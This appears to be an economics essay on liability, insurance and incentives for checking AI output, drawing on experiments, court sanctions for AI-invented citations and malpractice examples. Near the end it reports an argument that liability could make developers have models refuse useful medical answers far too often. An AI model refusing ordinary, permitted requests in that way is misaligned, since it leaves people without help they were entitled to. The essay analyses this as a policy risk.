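| No AI | Works by hand, 7.1 | Works by hand, 7.1 |
| AI available | Delegates without checking, 4.9 | Works by hand, 7.1 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for a full check | Delegates and checks, 5.6 | Delegates and checks, 5.6 |
| Bonus of 1.1 for a correct result | Works by hand, 6.2 | Works by hand, 6.3 |

The slower employee saves 1.5 in effort by delegating and loses 1.4 because failures are more frequent. This leaves the employee slightly better off, but the firm loses more than 2. Increasing the damages the firm owes would not change the employee's choice unless the firm responded by changing the employee's pay, supervision or access to the AI.

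A reward for checking makes the slower employee check, which helps the firm, but it also tempts the quicker one to stop working by hand, because only someone who delegates to the AI can earn it. Huang and colleagues found that the range of employees whose work gets worse with AI became narrower with a smaller reward, though the effect varied with ability. In the table, rewarding correct results does better than rewarding checks for both employees, but the firm must then learn which results were correct, and an error may surface years later or never. If the firm has to reward checking instead, it should pay employees for finding planted errors rather than for reporting that they checked.

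The firm gains more from employees who check well. If the slower employee's full check found two-thirds of the AI's errors, that employee would check without a bonus and the firm's payoff would rise to 8.7. Buying a better AI can lower the firm's payoff. If the AI's success rate rose from 65% to 70%, the quicker employee would start delegating without checking, and the payoff would fall from 7.1 to 6.2.

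Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases without AI and in 15 with it, and spent about a third less time per case on average when using AI. This fits an employee giving up accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases is too small to support that explanation.

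### Insurance

Insurance can also shift the loss away from the person who checks. If an insurer covers every claim for a fixed premium, the firm gains nothing by checking. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can avoid it by charging $40 a draft when the firm checks and $200 when it doesn't. The firm then saves $160 by checking, which is what the check is worth to society.

The insurer can charge such premiums only if it knows whether the firm checks. Shavell notes that insurers can observe safety equipment more easily than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a law firm runs software that looks up every citation, but not that a partner read the brief. It could instead make the firm bear part of each loss. That part would have to exceed $3,125 to make the firm do a $50 check.

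An insurer can also base next year's premium on the number of claims, without knowing anything about the firm's checks. A firm that sends out 1,000 drafts a year can expect about 4 claims if it checks them and 20 if it doesn't. This method works only if errors are frequent and come to light quickly.

Firms with few assets have little reason to insure. If the firm with $3,000 bought full cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on third parties. The law could make cover compulsory, but Shavell's 2005 article shows that this can raise or lower care. The table gives the yearly net gain for a firm that can pay $3,000 of each claim under strict liability.

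| Cost of a check | No insurance | Full cover, insurer sees checks | Full cover, insurer does not see checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $127,000 | $128,000 | $50,000 |
| $50 | $25,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |

If a check costs $40, an uninsured firm stands to lose just enough from errors to make checking worthwhile, and a fixed-premium policy removes that incentive. If a check costs $50, the firm doesn't check even without insurance. Compulsory cover then helps even if the insurer can't observe whether the firm checks, because the $200 premium leads the firm to drop drafts whose benefits don't justify the harm they may cause.

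Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. For example, the law could admit only firms able to pay $3,200 of each claim, and all of these firms would make a check that costs $50. The requirement would also exclude some poorer firms whose work is worth more than the harm it does, so Shavell concludes that the best minimum is below the full loss.

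Some insurers have instead excluded generative AI from their policies. Bauer lists three exclusions (endorsements CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08) introduced from January 2026 by ISO/Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. Bauer also cites an "absolute" exclusion, form PC 51380, from the insurer W.R. Berkley. An endorsement takes effect only when an insurer adds it to a policy, so the existence of these forms does not show how many firms have lost cover.

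An insurance exclusion affects rich and poor firms differently. A firm that had insured at a fixed premium, but could pay the full $10,000 itself, now has a reason to make any check that costs less than $160. A firm with only $3,000 has a reason to make only checks that cost less than $48, and the people it harms can no longer collect from an insurer.

Bauer estimates the effect on sellers' promises to pay for AI failures, using six kinds of professional work in four legal systems. In the scenario with shared blind spots, these promises remain credible in 12 of the 24 combinations if insurance covers the failures, but in only 4 if it doesn't. Bauer acknowledges that the parameters are assumptions. Bauer also assumes that professional indemnity cover disappears, but the three Verisk forms amend general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and damaged property. The effect on bad advice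 will therefore depend on how many professional policies include similar exclusions.

Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell insurance themselves, by guaranteeing work against failure. A developer has an advantage over an ordinary insurer because it can measure its system's errors across many customers. But if it guarantees work that the customer was supposed to check, it faces the same moral hazard as that insurer.

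### Checks that help other firms

Checking can also produce knowledge that other firms use, such as software for finding errors, catalogues of common mistakes and court rulings on what counts as care. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will therefore check too little whenever liability is imperfect. In their derivation, each firm chooses an effort v at a cost κ(v) that rises ever more steeply. The combined effort of all firms, V, increases s, the share of AI work that people can afford to verify. Each firm bears a fraction ϑ of the social cost of unverified errors, and chooses its effort so that

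κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L · ∂s/∂V,

where L is the amount of AI work and τ measures how closely the AI follows human intentions. The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the part of its benefit that the firm takes into account. Effort is best for society when ϑ is 1, so any smaller fraction leads to too little.

The model's own assumptions do not support this suggestion that full liability would solve the problem, because shared knowledge would still be undersupplied. The model has infinitely many small firms, so no single firm can noticeably change the combined effort V. A firm that pays for all its own errors therefore gains nothing by adding to shared knowledge. For ϑ to equal 1, the firm would also have to count the errors prevented at every other firm, and ordinary liability does not make it do that.

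The equation also leaves out the main reason to check, which is to catch errors in the firm's own work. Catalini and colleagues model that decision separately, without spillovers, and find that a firm spends more on verification when its liability is greater. The standard example works the same way, and a fully liable firm makes the right number of checks. The undersupply is therefore in the tools and knowledge that make checking cheaper, and not necessarily in the checks themselves.

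Suppose a firm could spend $10,000 developing software that lowers the cost of a check from $50 to $40. Over a year, the software would be worth about $7,900 to a fully liable firm, so the firm wouldn't develop it for its own use alone. If ten such firms could use it, it would be worth about $79,000 in total.

Whether anyone develops the software depends on whether they can charge for it. The derivation assumes that the benefits spread freely, but Catalini and colleagues also describe verification as a company's most defensible advantage, which implies that firms can keep much of what they learn. A firm that can keep the software to itself can also sell it to the other nine firms, which makes the $10,000 worth spending. Firms cannot sell a court ruling or a published list of a model's typical mistakes, so those kinds of knowledge are the most likely to need public money.

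## Do people check more when errors cost them?

The models in the earlier sections assume that people check more when they stand to lose more from an error, and that more checking finds more errors. These are separate assumptions, since people could check more without finding more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people handle false AI answers and distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to check it, finding the error and acting on the result.

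### A bonus for working without the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone, at an effort cost of λ. Being right brings γ and being wrong costs β. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, the person does best to accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

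Suppose a person values the effort of working out an answer alone at $50. If being right rather than wrong is worth $500, they accept the AI's answer even when the AI is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. At $5,000, that margin shrinks to one point. Higher stakes therefore reduce overreliance in this model, but some remains unless working alone takes no effort. An employer could instead offset the effort by paying a bonus for each correct answer worked out alone. The bonus would equal the value of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right (λ/P_H), or $62.50 for someone who is right 80% of the time.

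Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus with 180 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform and split into three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 from correct answers under any of the three pay schemes.

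| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct answer worked out alone | None | 3p | 6p, only where the AI was unsure |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Acceptance of the AI's answers fell by more than 30 points under both bonuses, but accuracy changed by only about one point. Holstein and colleagues report the changes in accuracy as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and chance alone could normally produce differences that small in groups of 60. Their statistical test gives more weight to participants whose performance they could measure more precisely, which seems to have overstated the evidence. The seven-point gain in the last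 row is more promising, but doubtful for the same reason.

Some participants also collected the bonus without doing the work. In the flat-bonus group, participants chose to work alone and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Part of that increase must be honest agreement, since people who classify more photographs themselves will agree with the AI more often. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to "solve" photographs for the extra pay even when they thought the AI was right. Employers who reward reviewers for saying they checked risk the same response.

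The experiment shows that small payments can change how people use AI. It does not test the effect of damages, because the bonuses rewarded working alone, the most a participant could earn stayed the same, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

### A prize for accuracy

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) raised the reward for accuracy in *Bias in the Loop*, a study in which 2,784 online workers reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker reviewed ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Before the task, the researchers told a random half of the workers that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their £1.95 pay.

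The prize made no meaningful difference to accuracy, which was about two-thirds. Beck and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that it would. They suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, that the prize was too small, or that people did not expect to win it. Only one worker in ten could win, so the prize was worth 7.5p on average. Workers who felt sure of winning or losing also had little reason to try harder, whereas a liable firm pays for each additional error. Because the sample was large, the result is good evidence that a small prize does not help, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a $10,000 claim.

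Another part of the experiment varied the work involved in reporting an error. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. The standard example assumes that correcting an error takes no work once it is found. If correction does take work, an employee has a reason not to find errors, and a firm that pays by the draft strengthens that reason.

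Workers' attitudes predicted their accuracy better than the prize did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view let more errors through and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This fits the idea that overtrust weakens checking, but it is a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not make them better reviewers.

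### Experts who defer to an AI

The workers in both experiments reviewed unfamiliar material. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested people in their own profession in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). In this preregistered experiment, teachers reviewed a student's work alongside a score that the researchers had deliberately set too high or too low. A randomly assigned label attributed the score to a person or an AI. The experiment included more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

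When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective mark if the score was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a human's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that the AI was competent, and their ratings of its ability and responsibility statistically explained more than half of the effect. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score.

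Overtrust in this experiment therefore depended on the direction of the error, which the models of overtrust leave out. If insurance claim reviewers behave like these teachers, they will correct fewer of an AI's wrongful refusals than of its wrongful payments, although the refusals are the errors that harm patients. The 22% is a relative figure, so it does not show how many marks a student would lose. The teachers also had nothing at stake, and the researchers did not test whether a penalty would make them defer less.

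None of these three experiments varied who pays for an error, and studies that do so seem to be scarce. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors, classified by what the researchers changed to prompt more scrutiny. The changes include warnings, source links, explanations and descriptions of where the AI tends to fail, but not liability. Holstein and colleagues say the effect of incentives on people working with AI advice is largely unexplored. In a related experiment on blame, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished decision-makers no less for following a person's advice than for following an AI's. The experiment measured how observers assign punishment but did not test whether the prospect of punishment makes people check the advice.

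### Invented citations in court

Lawyers face penalties for AI errors, and invented citations are easy to check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that finds the case a citation points to, and a service that lets developers check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. If higher stakes improve checking at all, they should improve how lawyers check citations.

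The main record is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 at the end of that December (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries by October 2026, some of them only suspected cases.

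The total is still rising, but new cases fell during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first part of the fourth. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases, since the most recent quarters are probably the least complete. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives similar figures for October, with 1,264 of 2,203 cases from 2026.

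Most people who file invented citations are representing themselves. Hicks puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 worldwide. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 40% of US cases to lawyers. Lee attributes 18% of the British entries to lawyers and 64% to people without a lawyer.

A fake citation can damage a self-represented litigant's own case, but these litigants often cannot check citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, note that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. A larger fine would not make someone check for a risk they do not know about. Judges also tend to be lenient with them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were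 not imposing large fines on non-lawyers.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 cases involving American lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up much of the profession, so the figure does not show that their lawyers are more careless. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case. One appeared in four within 30 days, so the later filings may already have been with the courts when the first ruling came.

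### What a careless lawyer can expect to pay

Sanctions vary widely. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts at least $145,000 in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. One lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 of that in penalties and costs, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed another $30,000. Everyone else in the tally paid about $5,000 in total. The tally is incomplete, because it includes only $250 for February, and Coale's *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (2026) reports that another federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 that month. But even if the total were much larger, the average fine would be small, since UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases that quarter.

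Lawyers can face professional discipline as well as financial penalties. UIC Law Library describes a lawyer who had to pay the other side more than $55,000 in fees. The court also referred the lawyer to the state bar and recommended that it find them incompetent to practise. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Nearly all the serious errors brought serious consequences, but lawyers who promptly admitted the error fared much better. Such leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, but it also makes filing an unchecked brief less risky.

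Whether a fine makes checking worthwhile depends on how often the AI invents citations and how often the court notices. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the default model in free ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, errors are independent, and a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour needs five minutes to look up each citation. Checking them all then costs $500.

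| Share of citations invented | Chance of at least one in the brief | Detection rate at which a $500 check pays | Detection rate at which a $20 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 74% | 27% | 1% |
| 1.23% | 22% | 91% | 4% |

The last two columns assume a $2,500 fine and ignore the lawyer's reputation and any harm to the client. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would often skip a $500 check, especially with the more accurate model. If software cuts the cost of checking the whole brief to $20, even a small chance of detection gives that lawyer reason to check. A court would have to impose a $62,500 fine to have the same effect on the $500 check. For invented citations, making the check cheaper therefore seems more practical than multiplying the fine.

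### Why the counts do not measure deterrence

Several courts have concluded that sanctions are not working. One wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" (quoted by Liu and colleagues). The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and warnings from judges, and cited 239 cases involving American lawyers.

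The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people draft with AI, what share of those filings contain an invented citation that nobody removed, and what share of the filings with invented citations courts notice and report. Only the second reflects how carefully people check, and it also depends on how often the AI invents citations. Suppose the use of AI doubles and courts notice and report twice as large a share of the filings with invented citations. Recorded cases would quadruple even if people checked exactly as before. If recorded cases only tripled, the share of AI-drafted filings with an invented citation would have fallen by a quarter.

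The use of AI has grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that self-represented cases in American federal courts have risen since generative AI appeared, and that the parties file more documents in each. In *The New Pro Se* (2026), complaints that appeared to be AI-written were more likely to be dismissed than others. They also cited more authorities, which creates more chances for a fake citation.

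Detection has probably improved too. Charlotin now finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to Robert. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to look for fake citations. The ABA Journal describes an appeal that failed because the appellant's lawyer had copied the other side's fake cases into a proposed order without verifying them. Even so, UNC Law Library notes that the public sees only the fakes that someone caught and a court reported.

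The decline in 2026 is equally poor evidence that sanctions work. In Robert's article, Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools. Liu and colleagues found that error rates had stopped falling, but this does not contradict Charlotin, because they tested free models released up to late 2025. Errors may also be becoming harder to count. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations and statements of law, which a search for the case name will not reveal.

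Cao's claim that sanctions keep lawyers checking is therefore still untested. Researchers could test it by sampling briefs at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and comparing courts before and after they introduced tougher penalties. Large audits are feasible. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Comparing that total with the number of court cases would not show what sanctions achieve, even though authors and reviewers in science rarely face similar penalties, because the court cases include only the fakes that were caught, while Yin estimated all of them.

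### Doctors and the fear of a claim

None of the evidence so far comes from doctors who might face a malpractice claim. Cao counts clinical medicine among the fields where checking is still intact, because the stakes for patients are high, and cites AI systems that draft discharge summaries and emergency department notes for a clinician to review. These examples show that hospitals require a review, but not how many errors clinicians find or whether doctors would review less if patients could not sue.

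Fear of being sued could also make doctors less willing to overrule an AI. Suppose a doctor would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, and every error costs the doctor the same. The doctor should then rely on their own judgment, provided the effort is small. Now suppose an error costs twice as much if the doctor overruled the AI, because the patient's lawyer can show the jury a correct recommendation that the doctor rejected. If an error made by following the AI costs L, following it costs 0.15L on average, while relying on their own judgment costs 0.10 × 2L = 0.20L. The doctor therefore follows the less accurate AI, and patients suffer more errors. A standard of care based on medical custom has the opposite effect, because it encourages doctors to ignore advice that is new.

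Higher damages leave this distortion in place, because they raise both costs by the same proportion. The difference in how courts treat the two kinds of error matters more than the size of the award. Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors the same cases and the same AI advice under different malpractice rules, then recording how long they spent, when they overruled the AI and whether they were right. They could also compare American states, only some of which cap malpractice damages.

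The medical studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review test the effect of information rather than liability. In one, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, members of the public used AI models to identify a condition and decide what care to seek in realistic cases. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary sources. Doctors know much more, so the result may not apply to malpractice, but it shows that people using an AI can be much less accurate than the AI alone.

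### Trying harder without finding more

Beck and colleagues measured how often workers caught different kinds of errors. Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. They also often rejected correct figures. Just 21% accepted a correct figure that they could verify only if they knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

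The standard example assumes that a check catches 80% of errors, close to the rate for typing errors. At a catch rate of 31%, a check on the original system prevents $62 of expected harm instead of $160, so it isn't worth making if it costs $100. If a court doubled the damages to $20,000 an error to encourage care, the check would save the firm $124, and the firm would make it. There would be somewhat fewer errors, but the check would cost $38 a draft more than the harm it prevented. A firm that wrongly believed its reviewers caught 80% of errors would waste the same amount even without the higher damages.

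When reviewers cannot tell good drafts from bad, higher stakes may just make them reject more. Suppose they reject a fifth of the improved system's drafts at random, and a clerk with a 0.5% error rate redoes each rejected draft for $100. Expected harm falls from $100 to $90 a draft, but the extra work costs an average of $20 a draft. The reviewers would look more careful and fewer errors would reach third parties, but society would be $10 a draft worse off, before counting the reviewers' reading time.

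Errors in legal citations also vary in how hard they are to detect. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of an AI agent that Liu and colleagues built on GPT-5. The agent found every invented citation, 83% of the citations that misrepresented what a case held, and only 53% of those that pointed to the wrong page. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the test contained a planted error. In a real brief with fewer errors, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the warnings. A lawyer who feared a severe sanction would have to investigate every warning.

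Even a lawyer who knows about an error may not correct it properly. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500. He had a strong reason to get the correction right, and the cases were real and available, but correcting the account still required reading them.

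The studies that Blanchard and colleagues review suggest that reviewers do better when someone makes the errors easier to find. General warnings have weak and mixed effects. Links to sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier, while explanations without sources can make people trust right and wrong answers alike. In one study covering three kinds of task, people found more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Developers are usually in the best position to write such a description.

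## When liability stops people from using the AI

Liability can make people give up the AI even when it doesn't make them better at finding errors. A rule that doesn't forbid a use is still a de facto ban if it makes the use so costly that nobody undertakes it, or if nobody undertakes it because it can't be insured. Such a ban does damage only if the use was worth having, and some uses aren't because they do more harm than good.

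### Why liability need not be a ban

In the standard example, a strictly liable firm that can't find errors drops the 500 drafts worth less than $200 and keeps producing the other 500. If the expected harm rose from $200 to $500 a draft, the firm would stop using the AI altogether. That would be the right outcome, since no draft is worth more than $400. So if a firm stops using the AI because of liability, that doesn't prove the rule was too harsh.

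The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues for liability over bans with the example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. Banning trains would prevent the fires, but society would lose the transport. A railway that has to pay for the crops can keep running only if its trains are worth more than the fires destroy. Wentworth would make AI developers pay for hallucinations, and even for deepfakes and fake reports that users produce on purpose. He argues that some of a product's many users will always be careless or malicious, and that only the designer can make it safer for all of them. He expects developers to raise their prices to cover the cost, and most uses to continue. When American employers became liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, they kept hiring and made their factories safer.

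Critics of the proposal replied that liability for unforeseeable misuse would effectively ban AI for any developer with enough money to be worth suing. A model often cannot detect why a user wants a piece of code, just as a chainsaw cannot detect that its owner is attacking someone. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet. He expects virtually every court to refuse to hold the developer strictly liable for the theft.

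Developers can sometimes price unforeseeable misuse. If one draft in 1,000 helps someone commit a $5,000 fraud, the developer can add $5 to the price of each draft without knowing which user will be the fraudster. If one draft in 100 million leads to a $1 billion loss, the average cost is only $10 a draft, but a developer with $100 million cannot pay the claim, and an insurer with no record of such losses cannot easily set a premium. A cautious developer may then leave the market to a poorer one with less to lose. The critics' objection is therefore convincing for rare, enormous losses but much less so for common, moderate ones.

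### When worthwhile uses disappear

Let b be what a use is worth to everyone who benefits, c the cost of care, and h the expected harm that remains. The use is worthwhile if b is greater than c + h. The user considers only their own benefit, v, and their expected bill for damages, legal costs and insurance, L. They go ahead if v is greater than c + L. A rule therefore stops a worthwhile use when

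b > c + h, but v < c + L.

Liability can stop people from using the AI when its use would be worthwhile only if users must pay more than the harm, or if some of the benefit goes to other people. When the AI would replace other work, its benefit v is its advantage over that work, so the liability rule for that work matters too.

**Damages and legal costs.** Suppose courts award more than the $10,000 that an error costs the third party. The table shows the number of drafts and the yearly net gain if the user is strictly liable.

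| Award per error | A check costs $50 | No check works |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 775; $120,000 | 500; $50,000 |
| $15,000 | 725; $120,000 | 250; $37,500 |
| $20,000 | 675; $118,000 | 0; $0 |

Excessive awards do little damage when output is easy to check, because the firm can avoid most of them by checking, but when nobody can check the output, doubling the award stops people from using the AI.

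An award above the loss is not excessive if many victims never claim. If half of all errors go unnoticed, awards of $20,000 bring the firm's average payment back to $200 a draft. Wentworth generally opposes punitive damages but allows this as a possible exception. But errors in outputs that nobody can verify are the most likely to go unnoticed, so a court may have good reason to increase awards in the same cases where increasing them too much would stop people from using the AI.

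Legal costs have a similar effect. If the firm spends $5,000 defending each claim, its costs rise by $100 a draft. When no check works, it produces only 250 drafts, for a net gain of $12,500. The firm is right to count the lawyers' time, which is a real cost, but if claims were cheaper to settle, it would produce many of the drafts it now forgoes.

Liability also exceeds the harm done when users must pay for losses they did not cause. Wentworth would make hospitals liable for any harm that happens on their watch, so that they gain nothing from tests that only make them look careful. Critics gave the example of a car-crash victim who will die without treatment and has an 80% chance of surviving with it. If hospitals owed $12.5 million per death, a hospital would pay an average of $2.5 million for admitting such a patient, even though treatment could only help. Strict liability for AI errors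 therefore needs to be limited to the harm the error caused, excluding harm from the patient's illness.

**Benefits to other people.** Suppose no check works and each draft brings $100 of benefit to people who pay nothing for it. The firm should then produce the 750 drafts worth more than $100 to it, for a net gain of $112,500. A strictly liable firm produces only 500. A firm liable only for negligence has no duty to make a useless check, so it produces all 1,000. The net gain is $100,000 under either rule. Strict liability does better if the outside benefit is less than half the expected harm, and negligence does better if it is more.

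Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability for general-purpose AI is that it can lead developers to withhold useful answers. In his example, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer must pay for every such case, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. The problem is worse for a free chatbot or a flat subscription, because the developer earns no more from a valuable medical answer than from a recipe.

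Shavell and Weil have both replied that the government should subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. A payment of $100 a draft would solve the problem in the example, but a yearly grant would not, because it would leave the firm's choice about each draft unchanged. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that even a heavily subsidised developer would block a risky answer unless the subsidy depended on giving that answer, and he doubts that any government could run such a detailed scheme.

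When insurers exclude AI errors from their policies, small firms can be driven to stop using the AI while large firms continue. A firm that produces 1,000 unchecked drafts a year can plan for about 20 claims of $10,000 each. A small practice that produces 20 unchecked drafts a year has a 33% chance of at least one such claim. If each draft is worth $250 and insurance costs $200 a draft, the practice gains $50 a draft, or $1,000 a year. Without insurance, its average gain is the same, but it risks $10,000 or more in claims, and a cautious owner would give up the AI.

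### A harsher rule for AI than for people

Suppose a human draft costs $150 and carries $400 of expected harm, meaning 4% of drafts contain a costly error. The worker is careful, so nobody owes damages for these errors. An AI draft costs almost nothing and carries $200 of expected harm, for which the firm is strictly liable.

| | Human draft | AI draft | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost to society | $550 | $200 | |
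| Firm's bill, negligence for people and strict liability for AI | $150 | $200 | Human |
| Firm's bill, strict liability for both | $550 | $200 | AI |
| Firm's bill, negligence for both, no useful check | $150 | $0 | AI |

Under the unequal rules, the firm chooses the human to save itself $50 per draft, and the total cost per draft is $550 instead of $200. Third parties suffer twice as much harm as with the AI and receive no compensation. With the values used so far, the firm would produce the 625 human drafts worth more than $150 to it, although no draft is worth $550. Society would lose about $172,000 a year on net. If the same rule applied to both, the firm would choose the AI, but only strict liability would also make it drop the drafts worth less than the harm they cause.

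The firm would prefer the AI to a worker with a 4% error rate only if the AI's error rate were below 1.5%. This bias disappears if a check costs less than $110, because the firm's bill for a checked AI draft is then below $150. It also disappears if the firm can tell that the improved system is better and buy it for $30, because its total bill is then $130. The unequal rules are therefore most harmful when users can neither check the output nor observe the system's accuracy.

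Courts may also be harder on AI because it is new. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that unpredictable damage awards especially burden new products and so block some innovations that would have reduced accidents.

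A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, would narrow the gap between the rules for people and AI. Weil (2025) explains in *The case for AI liability* that he helped design it. The developer would be liable when the AI did something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would owe nothing for a misjudgment that a careful person might also make. But AI systems make some errors that careful people don't, such as inventing a source. If all the AI's errors were of that kind and all the worker's were excusable, the developer would pay the full $200, the worker's errors would cost the firm nothing, and the bias would return.

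### How the rules drift

A liability rule that is set correctly at first can move towards a de facto ban as courts and companies respond to it. Under strict liability, this happens as the cost of each draft rises. When no check works, every additional $40 per draft in awards, premiums or legal costs eliminates another 100 drafts, starting with the least valuable. The change is gradual, and the firm can see the cause in its bills.

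Under negligence, the standard of care may drift toward requiring checks that cannot work. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), a magazine article about vaccine lawsuits, describes one reason. A judge sees the person a product injured, but not the people who would lose its benefits if the maker changed it. Suppose no check works, but courts require a useless one costing $180 and award the full $10,000 for each error if the firm skips it. The firm makes the check, because $180 is less than the $200 it would expect to pay in damages. It produces 550 drafts, each of which costs society $380 ($180 for the check and $200 in expected harm). The net loss is about $50,000 a year, so a ban would be better.

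*Explainability matters* (2025) reviews evidence that doctors who fear malpractice claims order unnecessary tests and sometimes refuse high-risk patients. With AI, the same fear could lead a doctor to record a second check that could not have caught an error, or to avoid the AI in the most difficult cases, where it might help most.

Under developer liability, the developer may withdraw the product or forbid certain uses. Suppose the developer earns $1 on each of a million ordinary drafts and on each of 1,000 hospital drafts. Each hospital draft is worth $400 to the hospital and carries $200 of expected harm. If the developer charges everyone the same price, it loses $199 on every hospital draft, so it bans medical use in its terms. Society loses a net benefit of $200,000, although the hospital would have paid enough to cover the damages. A separate medical product would solve this, but the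 developer will create one only if it expects enough sales to justify it. Ramakrishnan also expects liability to steer developers from consumer chatbots towards business customers, because some consumers will use a chatbot during a mental health crisis.

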